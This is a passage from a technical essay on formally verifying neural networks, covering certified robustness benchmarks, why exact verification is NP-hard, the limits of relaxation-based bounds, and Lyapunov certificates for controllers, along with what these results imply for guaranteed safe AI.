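| CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | 16.26 | 7.33 | 9.46 |
| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | 31.56 | 6.15 | 19.86 |

On CIFAR-10, robustness reduces accuracy about twice as much at the larger radius as at the smaller one. Requiring proof also reduces clean accuracy twice as much at the larger radius, but it reduces robust accuracy by nearly the same amount at both.

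These figures probably understate the loss in both clean and robust accuracy. Larger adversarially trained networks do better under attack than this teacher, so using them for comparison would widen the gap to the certified results. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, put the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 95%. However, SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255 would cut the gap in robust accuracy to 1.6 points, although its clean accuracy is nearly as low as the student's.

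Robustness would reduce accuracy even with a perfect verifier. A robust classifier can't rely on patterns that help identify an object but are so faint that an attacker can erase them within the allowed radius. Some images may also become ambiguous once an attacker can alter them. Altstidl and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Sun suggesting that Bayes error, the error that even the best possible classifier would make, may limit certified accuracy.

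In another experiment, Melis and colleagues trained a student at 8/255 to imitate an adversarially trained teacher, but without any penalty on the proved worst case. It reached 77.08% clean accuracy and 41.64% under AutoAttack, within two points of its teacher on both. The certified student's clean accuracy is 23 points lower. The comparison isn't exact, because the certified student's teacher was somewhat less accurate, but most of the difference must come from the penalty that makes the network provable.

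### Why exact verification is hard

Most of these networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If we knew which ReLUs were active (had positive inputs), the network would reduce to a linear formula, and linear programming, a standard method, could quickly find the smallest margin in an ℓ∞ ball. But each ReLU may be active for some inputs in the ball and inactive for others, so a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations to check. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which can have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

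Katz and colleagues avoided most of these combinations in practice, but they also argued that no shortcut can work for every network. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3SAT, gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" is 1 − x, and an "or" of three terms is

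1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃).

The value for each clause is 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. The network's output is the sum of these values, so it can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for deciding whether any allowed input produces a given output would therefore solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly. 3SAT is NP-complete, so no such method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

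The original proof had gaps. For example, some inputs between 0 and 1 could pass as solutions even though they stood for neither true nor false. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* and showed that the problem is still NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for specifications that limit each variable separately, as an ℓ∞ ball does. They also showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs.

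NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all possible networks, and it leaves open how hard the networks that people actually train are to verify. Modern complete verifiers use a method called branch-and-bound, which works well when the network is an easy case:

1. The verifier computes a quick bound on the margin with a relaxation. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished.
2. Otherwise, it picks an unstable ReLU, meaning one that could be either active or inactive in the ball, and splits the problem into those two cases.
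3. It computes a new bound for each case. The bounds are usually tighter because the chosen ReLU is now linear.
4. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found an adversarial example or run out of time.

A verifier only needs to split unstable ReLUs, which are active for some inputs in the ball and inactive for others. With 10 unstable ReLUs there are at most 1,024 cases, but with 100 there may be about 10³⁰. Certified training can therefore make verification much faster by reducing the number of unstable ReLUs, without making the network smaller.

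Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) show the effect in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, using two MNIST networks with the same design, 200 hidden units each and almost the same clean accuracy. They ran an exact verifier for up to an hour per image at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. For the network with certified training, the verifier settled every image and proved 85.55% robust. For the network with adversarial training, it proved 65.63% robust, found errors for 16.25% and left 18% undecided.

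### How bounds lose information

Relaxations are fast because they discard information. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and part of a network computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

For any x between 0 and 1, x − x is 0, but interval arithmetic returns the range [−1, 1]. It gives each term the range [0, 1] and then subtracts the ranges, so the lowest possible result is 0 − 1 and the highest is 1 − 0. Because it records only a range for each term, it includes cases where one term is 1 and the other is 0, even though both terms are the same number.

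Linear relaxations keep more information by recording how each unit depends on earlier ones. In this example x is never negative, so each ReLU equals x, and the verifier gets x − x = 0. If x can instead lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the ReLU's graph bends at 0, and the smallest convex shape that contains it is a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). At x = 0, this triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5. Each ReLU has its own triangle, so the verifier can only bound the difference between −0.5 and 0.5. That is tighter than the interval result, which is still [−1, 1], but only a relaxation that treats both ReLUs together can record that their outputs are equal and return the exact answer, 0.

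Such errors can grow quickly with depth. Take two values u and v, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes

s = (u + v)/2 and d = (u − v)/2,

and the next computes s + d and s − d, which are u and v again. The intervals for s and d are both [−1, 1], which is correct. But s and d can't both be 1, since s is 1 only when u and v are both 1, and then d is 0. Interval arithmetic loses this fact and returns [−2, 2] for s + d and for s − d. Every pair of layers doubles the error in this way, so after 20 layers the intervals are [−1,024, 1,024] for values that never leave [−1, 1]. (ReLUs don't prevent this if the network adds a large enough constant before each one and subtracts it afterwards, which keeps them all active.)

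Linear relaxations are exact in that example too, but they lose some precision at every unstable ReLU. Salman and colleagues note that these losses compound. The shape of each relaxation depends on the range of the unit's input, so loose ranges in early layers make the relaxations in later layers looser.

Lipschitz bounds are also computed layer by layer. Orthogonal layers keep them from growing with depth, but the resulting limit applies everywhere, including where the classifier doesn't need it. Altstidl and colleagues found that many CIFAR-10 test images had certified radii well beyond the target. This extra robustness doesn't improve the benchmark score, and it may use up capacity that could have improved accuracy elsewhere.

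### Limits for convex relaxations

The triangle is the best possible convex relaxation of a single ReLU whose input range is known. Salman and colleagues proved that this sets a limit for a class of verifiers that relax each activation separately, provided the allowed inputs form a convex set, such as a norm ball. Some of these verifiers solve the relaxed problem directly and others solve its dual, but both have the same best achievable bound, which Salman and colleagues call the convex relaxation barrier. The theorem does not cover semidefinite relaxations, Lipschitz bounds, randomized smoothing, or verifiers that split cases or relax several units together.

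Salman and colleagues measured the gap between the barrier and exact robustness, which the theorem doesn't quantify, in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time. For the adversarially trained MNIST network above, the best relaxation in the class certified 38.41% of images at a radius of 0.1, and one that needs less computation certified 28.66%. The exact verifier had proved 65.63% of the images robust, so at least 27% were robust but no verifier in the class could certify them. For the network with certified training, the best relaxation certified 82.76% of images, less than three points below the exact figure. The barrier is severe for some networks and mild for others, and Salman and colleagues acknowledge that training might produce networks for which these relaxations are accurate.

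Two kinds of relaxation can get past this particular barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a tighter relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time but uses more information about its inputs. A fast verifier based on it outperformed the best possible verifier restricted to triangles. Multi-neuron relaxations go further and bound several ReLUs together. For example, a network can compute the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 as

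x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The true maximum is 1. A triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5, while a multi-neuron relaxation gives exactly 1.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that even these relaxations can't be exact for every network. In their example, the possible values of two units form a small triangle at the origin with an arm along each axis, reaching (2, 0) and (0, 2). The smallest convex shape around this set also contains (1, 1), the point halfway between the ends of the arms, but no input produces it. The rest of the network computes

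|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|,

which is at least 1 for every real input but 0 at (1, 1). A relaxation that treats one layer at a time can't rule out that point, so it can't prove a lower bound above 0, however many neurons it considers together. Multiplying the final weights makes the error as large as anyone likes.

The general theorem is that the error of any such relaxation, over any set of inputs bounded by flat faces, can be made arbitrarily large by choosing a suitable ReLU network. It also covers relaxations that handle several layers together, up to any fixed share of the network short of all of it. Mao and colleagues proved this by inserting layers that do nothing between the two parts of the network that the relaxation would need to handle together. A convex relaxation of the entire network would be exact, but computing one is as hard as the original problem. Similar results hold for other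 common activation functions.

Multi-neuron relaxations do help in two ways. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) showed that the triangle relaxation can't exactly bound any network that computes even the larger of two numbers. Mao and colleagues proved that for every continuous function made of linear pieces, there is a network that computes it and that multi-neuron relaxations can bound exactly. Their general construction requires the exact bounds in advance, so it isn't practical. They also proved that, compared with a single-neuron relaxation, the best layerwise multi-neuron relaxation never increases the number of cases branch-and-bound needs in the worst case, and sometimes reduces it exponentially. However, each case takes much longer to solve, and the number of cases can still grow exponentially.

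### Limits for interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic is looser than any of these relaxations, and Mirman and colleagues proved that it fails on a very simple task. Points at −2 and 2 on a line belong to one class, and a point at 0 belongs to the other. The midpoints between the classes are −1 and 1, so a perfectly robust classifier would give the same answer throughout any radius below 1 around each point. A network with one hidden layer can do this, but there is no feed-forward ReLU network of any size for which interval arithmetic can prove it at every such radius.

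The proof relies on a network's score changing continuously. The score must be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so it is 0 at −1, and by the same reasoning it is 0 at 1. Mirman and colleagues proved that whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two points, there is a smaller range strictly between them for which the interval computed by interval arithmetic includes that output. So for some range inside (−1, 1), the computed interval contains 0, and interval arithmetic cannot prove that the scores there are positive, although they all are.

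This result assumes that a proof is required at every radius up to the midpoint, but benchmarks use a fixed radius. Baader, Mirman and Vechev had proved in 2020 that networks suited to interval arithmetic can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. For networks with only one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues found a limit that also applies at smaller radii. If points of alternating classes lie 2 apart and there are at least 2/α + 5 of them (rounding 2/α up), no such network can have an interval proof at radius α for all of them. At a radius of 0.5, this minimum is nine points.

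The two impossibility results help explain why interval-trained networks need depth and lose accuracy near class boundaries. They don't predict a specific certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they leave open whether larger networks or better training could do much better than 36% at 8/255.

### Why dimension limits randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing doesn't compute bounds for individual layers, so none of these limits apply to it. Its difficulty with ℓ∞ comes from the number of input values, d. Converting a certificate from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ shrinks its radius from R to R/√d, and no conversion can give a larger one.

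If randomized smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius of R, the largest ℓ∞ radius it can certify is R/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. This limit follows from the worst-case base classifier in the proof by Cohen and colleagues, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. Moving every pixel value by ε produces a shift of length ε√d, and that classifier's smoothed answer can change once this length exceeds R. The label frequencies under noise can't rule out that the base network is this classifier, so no larger radius can be certified. This argument assumes Gaussian noise of the same strength in every pixel and a certificate that uses only the probabilities of the top two labels.

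The noise must grow in proportion to √d to keep the ℓ∞ radius fixed as images get larger. Suppose the base network gives the right label on 99% of noisy copies and a single rival label on the other 1%. Certifying a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 then requires a σ of about 0.75, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. On ImageNet pictures of the usual size, it requires a σ of about 5.2, so the typical noise in each pixel would be about five times the full range from black to white. Altstidl and colleagues left probabilistic methods out of their experiments partly because these methods had not achieved considerable ℓ∞ robustness.

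### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Although loose bounds can reduce accuracy, training networks with tighter ones usually makes the results worse in practice. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small MNIST network with five relaxations, using each for both training and certification at a radius of 0.3. They measured tightness by applying each relaxation to an ordinary network and recording how many images it certified across a range of radii. A higher score means a tighter relaxation.

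| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals reached 29.0%, while three of the tighter relaxations reached between 20.0% and 24.3%. CROWN ran out of memory.

Jovanović and colleagues proved that if one relaxation is always tighter than another, its best possible network certifies at least as many images. hBox is always tighter than intervals, but training with it gave a worse network, so the problem must lie in the search for good weights rather than in the solutions available. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that improves the bound, and this works well only if the bound responds smoothly to changes in the weights.

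Some tight bounds jump suddenly when a weight changes. In the earlier example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the network computes ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), where w is a trainable parameter. The answer is still always 0. While w is below 1, the ReLUs are unstable and hBox uses intervals for them, giving a lower bound of −1 − w. This bound approaches −2 as w rises towards 1. At w = 1 the ReLUs become always active, so hBox switches to an exact linear formula and the lower bound jumps to 0. From below 1, training would keep lowering w to improve the bound, even though the bound is much better once w reaches 1. Using intervals throughout avoids this jump.

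Other tight bounds are continuous but depend on the weights in a very complicated way. Jovanović and colleagues examined how the bound changes as the first layer's weights move along a straight line. The interval bound consists of straight pieces. The DeepZ and CROWN bounds are ratios of polynomials, whose degree has an upper limit of 18 million for a network with four linear layers of 100 units. Such curves can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

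To test the effect of jumps more directly, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately widened the intervals before each ReLU. One version did this smoothly, while the others added jumps but kept the intervals slightly tighter than the smooth version did. At one setting, the smooth version certified 80.0% of MNIST images and a version with a few jumps certified 81.8%, but the version with the most jumps averaged only 57.0%. The harm from jumps can therefore outweigh the benefit of tighter intervals. The evidence for the second explanation is weaker because the relaxations differ in several ways at once. The researchers tried to repair the tight relaxations, but each change tended to damage another property, and none of the modified versions beat intervals.

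This is why current methods combine intervals with attacks. Intervals are easy to train with, but a network trained only on them has to become very simple to keep its bounds narrow. Adding attacks to the training target lets the network be less simple. Most methods use a weighted mix of the two, but TAPS, another recent method, splits the network. It trains the first part with intervals and the second with attacks, so that the intervals' overestimate and the attacks' underestimate partly cancel out.

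When Melis and colleagues reduced the weight on intervals in the mix from 5% to 0.05% on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply because the bounds had become too loose for the verifier. On CIFAR-10, the benefit of mixing is large at a radius of 2/255 but almost disappears at 8/255, where AD-CERT needs a much heavier weight on intervals.

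### What triggers each cause

These causes come from different features of the task. The first is the demand for robustness itself. The second is that the claim covers a continuous set with thousands of dimensions, so nobody can check its members one by one. The third is that the function is opaque. It came from training, so a verifier has no designer's explanation of why it works to help shorten the proof. The fourth is that most methods bound the network layer by layer. The table matches each cause with its triggers.

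| Cause | Trigger | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier can't use informative patterns that an attacker can erase | The demand for robustness itself | Every robust classifier, with or without a certificate |
| Exact verification can require exponentially many cases | A claim over a continuous high-dimensional set, combined with an opaque learned function | Complete verifiers |
| Bounds lose the links between units, and errors grow with depth | Layerwise bounding | Intervals and linear relaxations |
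| Convex relaxations include values that no input produces | Layerwise bounding | All convex relaxations that don't span the whole network |
| Noise must grow with the square root of the dimension | A claim over a continuous high-dimensional set, with distance measured in ℓ∞ | Randomized smoothing |
| Tighter bounds make good weights harder to find | Layerwise bounding during the training of an opaque learned function | Certified training |

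## The record as a proof of concept

Despite these difficulties, researchers have proved claims about trained networks that hold for infinitely many inputs. The favourable reading treats this as a first working example of what guaranteed safe AI needs. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers can train networks so that claims about every input in a set become provable.
2. Such a proof ends the cycle of new defences and new attacks, as long as attackers keep to the changes it covers.
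3. The same tools can prove properties other than robustness.
4. Guarantees for learned systems are therefore an engineering problem, which will yield to more effort.

The record supports the first two premises well. The third holds so far only for systems with few inputs, which makes the conclusion much less certain.

### Provable networks and the end of the arms race

How developers train a network strongly affects whether anyone can prove a claim about it, as the contrast between Melis and colleagues' teacher and student networks shows. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang trained a network together with its certificate and asked whether certificates could "end this arms race" between attackers and defenders.

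Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) note in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* that many models look robust against weak attacks but get essentially nothing right against stronger ones. A sound certificate can't fail this way on the inputs it covers, because it rules out every attack up to a given size. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% of CIFAR-10 test images against changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value. Assuming that rounding errors didn't invalidate the proofs, no attack within that limit could succeed on those images, including attacks that nobody had invented yet. The other 68% had no guarantee, and the proofs don't cover larger changes or different kinds of change, such as rotating the image.

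### Early links to AI safety

Security researchers expected proofs to matter before they had good ways to produce them. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, a 2017 post on the machine learning security blog cleverhans, predicted that any guarantee about which inputs a model handles correctly would "almost certainly be grounded in formal verification".

In February 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that good average performance isn't enough for a powerful AI system, because a single rare failure could quickly cause irreversible damage. He thought the difficulty of improving worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with existing methods might be impossible. He saw three possible approaches: training on adversarial examples, verification through such proofs, and looking inside models to understand their reasoning.

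Christiano identified two obstacles to verification. The first was the complexity of the models, which he thought might be manageable if developers trained a model to be easy to verify and the property was an easy one that the model satisfied with room to spare. The second was the specification, since nobody can write down exactly what counts as acceptable behaviour. This seemed to him more likely to be fatal. He suggested, among other things, using a slow but trusted model of a human overseer as the specification, then proving that a faster system meets it. He expected verification to be a partial solution that developers would need to combine with other methods.

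Certified training has confirmed part of what Christiano said about complexity, since training for provability does make proofs much easier. But image classifiers have to give up accuracy to become robust and don't satisfy robustness by a wide margin, so their record may overstate how hard it is to prove the easier properties he had in mind.

Kohli and his colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first published their 2019 article as "Towards Robust and Verified AI". They defined a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification. Their three goals were to search for bugs efficiently, to train models that meet their specifications, and to prove that the models do. They acknowledged that formal methods "do not easily scale to modern deep learning systems", but hoped that AI itself would help verification keep up as models grew. Kohli also discussed the research in a June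 2019 interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, which has a section on the long-term safety of artificial general intelligence.

Kohli and colleagues expected the next advance in training to come from tighter bounds on a network's outputs, but that hasn't happened as they hoped. Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter bounds usually trained worse networks, and most leading methods for ℓ∞ still use intervals. Kohli and colleagues also wanted to extend verification beyond small changes to images, to properties such as consistency with the laws of physics. There has been more progress on this, mostly with networks that control machines.

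### Collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five instructions: do nothing, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. The original design looks up each instruction in tables that take up about two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace them. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

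Katz and colleagues verified the ACAS Xu networks in 2017. They proved, for example, that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. They also found inputs that violated some other properties. Some of these checks took many hours. ACAS Xu has since become a standard benchmark, and the leading verifiers in the annual VNN-COMP competition settle nearly all of its cases within about two minutes each.

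This is good evidence for the third premise, because the properties are about giving the right instruction and cover large ranges of inputs. It also supports the fourth, since better methods made the proofs much faster. But the proofs cover only one instruction at a time, and whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of instructions and on how the aircraft move.

### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

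Control engineers have a way to prove where a series of decisions will lead. Suppose that a controller π reads the state x of a machine, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and chooses an action. The dynamics f, which are equations for how the machine moves, then give the next state:

x_next = f(x, π(x)).

A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number, rather like an amount of energy. It is 0 at the target state and positive everywhere else. The controller is stable if every step reduces V by at least a fixed fraction κ:

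V(x_next) ≤ (1 − κ) × V(x).

With κ = 0.1, V is at most about 0.5% of its starting value after 50 steps, and it keeps shrinking towards 0, so the machine approaches its target. The verifier only has to check one step from each state, but the result holds for an unlimited number of steps.

For example, suppose the state is a single number x, the target is 0, and each step multiplies the state by 1.2 and then adds the controller's action. Without control, the state would grow forever. If the action is −0.7x, the next state is 0.5x. With V = x², each step cuts V to a quarter of its previous value.

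But real motors have limited force. If the action can't go beyond 1 in either direction, a state of 4 still moves toward the target, to 3.8, but a state of 6 moves away, to 6.2. So the controller works only from states between −5 and 5. Engineers call this set of starting states the region of attraction, and the goal of verification is to certify as much of it as possible.

A barrier certificate proves that a machine never leaves a safe set, whether or not it reaches a target. It uses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and 0 on its boundary. The condition is that, everywhere in the safe set,

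rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

where α is a positive constant. This means that h can fall, but only slowly when it is close to 0, and it can't fall at all at the boundary. Suppose that h is a robot's distance from a wall, the controller sets the robot's speed, and α is 0.5 per second. The robot may then approach at up to 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, but at no more than 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away.

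On a small scale, these certificates have all three components of guaranteed safe AI. The dynamics are the world model, the requirement to reach the target or stay in the safe set is the specification, and a program verifies that the controller meets the specification. Robustness certificates have no world model, so they are further from the safety proposals.

### How α,β-CROWN checks a controller

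When the controller is a neural network, nobody can check these inequalities by hand. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to check them with α,β-CROWN, a verifier originally built for robustness. For stability, the user chooses a box of states around the target and a threshold ρ. The verifier must prove that for every state x in the box, either V(x) is at least ρ, or the next step both reduces V by enough and stays inside the box. If the proof succeeds, every state in the box where V is below ρ belongs to the region of attraction.

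The verifier combines the dynamics, the controller and V into a single function F, which is positive wherever the condition holds. It first searches for a counterexample by moving many trial states in directions that lower F. If it finds none, it uses branch-and-bound with linear relaxations, but it splits the box of states instead of the unstable ReLUs. Linear bounds fit better on smaller boxes, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

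The same steps work for barrier certificates with a different F. The tutorial by Li and colleagues also gives a version of the stability condition that allows for bounded external disturbances.

Certified training helps here too. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) divided the box into parts and split the hardest ones further as training went on. They trained the controller to improve the proved bounds on every part, then gave the parts to α,β-CROWN as a starting point. The controllers were tiny, with two to four layers and eight units in each hidden layer. The table gives results for five of the machines, all simulated. Its last column compares the volume of the certified region with that of the whole box.

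| Machine | State dimensions | Verification time | Boxes from further splitting | Share of box certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum (large torque) | 2 | 1.8 seconds | 12 | 88% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 2.7 seconds | 17,940 | 8% |
| Aircraft taking off and landing vertically | 6 | 16 seconds | 41 million | 0.9% |
| Quadrotor drone moving in a plane | 6 | 49 seconds | 154 million | 1.0% |
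| Quadrotor that sees only distance readings | 8 | 0.8 hours | 2.7 billion | 0.1% |

The last quadrotor has eight dimensions because the proof must also cover errors in the controller's estimate of the drone's state. The small shares partly reflect physical limits, since a drone moving outwards at the edge of the box will leave it whatever the controller does. Volumes also shrink quickly as dimensions increase, so a region with 0.1% of the volume of an eight-dimensional box is equivalent to a box about 43% as wide in each direction.

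Progress on these machines has been fast. The previous best method, from *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024), trained on counterexamples instead of proved bounds. Its controller for the eight-dimensional quadrotor took 8.9 hours to verify, and Shi and colleagues certified a region 164 times larger in less than a tenth of the time.

### The limit on dimensions

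The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Halving a box along every dimension gives 4 boxes in two dimensions, 256 in eight and 4,096 in twelve. For the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image, it would give more than 10⁹²⁴. Shi and colleagues say that their work and earlier work on stability are limited to low-dimensional systems, and they warn that verifying systems with too many dimensions may be fundamentally infeasible.

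Those results treat time as a series of short steps. Proofs for continuous time are harder because the verifier must also bound how steeply V changes in each direction. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), which shares four of the tutorial's five authors, attempts such proofs. On systems with two dimensions, α,β-CROWN took three to four seconds, while dReal, an older general-purpose solver, took between two minutes and eleven hours. On the four-dimensional cart and pole, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal returned no answer.

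α,β-CROWN took 58 hours to prove that a six-dimensional quadrotor never leaves a certain set of states once it is inside, and it did not prove that the quadrotor reaches its target. For a twelve-dimensional quadrotor, which moves in all three dimensions of space, the researchers proved neither property. They simulated more than a million flights from the region they hoped to certify, and all of them reached the target, but longer searches often found states that violated the Lyapunov condition.

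Certificates for image classifiers cover thousands of dimensions but only a tiny ball around each image, while certificates for controllers cover a large region in only a few dimensions. If the safety proposals relied on weight-level verification, they would need proofs about large regions in many dimensions, which neither line of work has produced.

### The adversarial spheres study

Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024), in *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, tried to extend proofs about large regions to more dimensions. David Dalrymple is also the first author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", and worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder with a programme on such guarantees. The study used a synthetic task called adversarial spheres, in which a network must tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lies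 on. Networks quickly learn to do this with high accuracy, but attackers can still easily find points that the networks get wrong.

The specification was perfect recall on the inner sphere, meaning that the network must never assign a point on it to the outer sphere. To guarantee this, Soletskyi and Dalrymple proved that the network's score stays at or below 0 for every point within distance 1 of the centre. They used a semidefinite relaxation from *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang. It starts from the fact that z = ReLU(x) exactly when

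z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z × (z − x) = 0.

The semidefinite relaxation treats the products of pairs of values in the network as unknowns in a matrix. Requiring these products to be fully consistent would make the problem as hard as exact verification, so the method keeps only a weaker condition that a computer can handle efficiently. Working with pairs preserves links between units that simpler relaxations lose. Soletskyi and Dalrymple proved that for large random networks with one hidden layer, linear bounds over the ball grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs, while the semidefinite bound stays roughly constant.

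They then trained networks with two hidden layers to meet the specification, adjusting the weights and the proof together:

| Inputs | Accuracy | Time to verify with semidefinite bound | Time with α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.8% | 0.4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 7 | 95.3% | 0.6 seconds | 14.3 seconds |
| 10 | 96.9% | 2.4 seconds | 7,484 seconds |
| 20 | 93.0% | 10.4 seconds | timed out |
| 40 | 91.8% | 163 seconds | timed out |

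Between 7 and 10 inputs, each extra input multiplied α,β-CROWN's running time by about eight. The semidefinite method reached 40 inputs with no clear loss of accuracy, on a network with 240 hidden units and about 20,000 parameters. This supports the third and fourth premises, because a better relaxation removed an apparent exponential barrier.

However, the guarantee covers only one of the two classes. The relaxation is convex, so any bound it proves for the outer sphere also applies to everything inside that sphere, including the inner sphere. At 40 inputs, all the network's errors must be on the outer sphere, where it gets about 16% of points wrong. The method also worked badly when cubes replaced the spheres and ℓ∞ replaced ℓ2. Accuracy fell from 98.6% with two inputs to 61.7% with five, where guessing would score 50%. Soletskyi and Dalrymple suspect that the bound becomes too loose to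 guide training. They proposed applying the method to controllers next, but the study involved no machine or dynamics.

### Whether anyone would pay for the guarantee

A valid proof protects nobody if users prefer a more accurate system without one. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues' certified network is less accurate than its adversarially trained teacher, both on clean images (by about 20 points) and under AutoAttack. If somebody discovered an attack that fooled the teacher every time, the certified network would still classify at least 35.84% of attacked images correctly, but it would give more correct answers overall than the teacher only if attackers altered more than about 36% of all images.

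That calculation counts all errors equally. If one successful attack could be disastrous, a buyer might accept more ordinary mistakes to get a guarantee, although 64% of images would still have no guarantee. The increase in ordinary mistakes also varies with the task and is very small on MNIST.

Supporters of verification can reply that safety-critical industries already accept extra work and lower capacity for the sake of safety. Aviation regulators, for example, expect makers of the most critical flight software to test every condition in every decision in the code. Railways keep trains far enough apart to stop safely, even though this limits how many can run. The comparison works well for controllers. The eight-dimensional quadrotor took 2.8 hours to train and verify, which is a trivial amount of time for an aircraft maker, and a certified region resembles the operating limits that pilots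 already observe.

The railway comparison works less well for image classifiers. Keeping trains apart makes a railway less convenient but safer, whereas a classifier that makes more mistakes may be more dangerous in ordinary use. There is also little evidence that industry would adopt verified networks, since the controllers described here ran only in simulation and the ACAS Xu networks were research prototypes.

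## The record as a warning

The same results look less encouraging when set against how little each certificate claims. The cautionary reading has five premises:

1. Robustness within a norm ball is one of the easiest safety-relevant properties to state.
2. After years of work on shared benchmarks, researchers can prove it for only a limited share of inputs.
3. The causes of the difficulty are not peculiar to robustness.
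4. Frontier models are much larger than the networks in the record, and the properties people want from them are harder to state.
5. The safety proposals need weight-level verification.

If all five hold, we shouldn't expect the proposals to deliver guarantees for frontier models without very different methods.

### Easy to state, hard to prove

The first premise is true. Robustness can be defined in one line without a world model, whereas nobody can define "causes no serious harm" so precisely. But how easy a property is to state doesn't determine how hard it is to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem also fits on one line, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. A developer can ensure that a classifier never answers "gibbon" by deleting the gibbon score from the last layer, which makes the proof trivial for a network of any size. So the premise helps the argument only if the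 properties that matter for safety are also at least as hard to prove as robustness.

The second premise is also true, especially at larger radii. For ℓ∞ perturbations at a radius of 8/255, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is below 42%. Lipschitz-bounded networks have improved faster, but mostly at small radii. Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with older designs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using generated training images for every network. At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt certifies 55.2% of images with 512 million parameters, and the best older design certifies 49.1% with 68 million. At 108/255, LipNeXt's lead over the best older design is only 0.5 points. In their CIFAR-10 comparison without generated images, AOL, a network from 2022, still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, with 49.0%.

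### Is robustness unusually hard?

One objection is that robustness is a poor guide to other properties because a classifier must be robust around every natural image. Photographs of cats and dogs vary widely, and the network must keep a safe distance between the two classes wherever they come close. Much of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 comes from this requirement and would remain even with a perfect verifier. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks support the objection, since verifiers now settle nearly all of their benchmark properties quickly, but they have only five inputs.

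Many safety properties are hard to guarantee for the same reason as robustness. A guarantee that a language model never gives usable instructions for making a pathogen must hold for every prompt, including those that attackers design to get around the model's training, whereas a robustness certificate covers only a small ball around one image. The record is a weaker warning for properties that a model satisfies by a wide margin, but nobody has shown that avoiding serious harm is one of them.

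### Compact proofs

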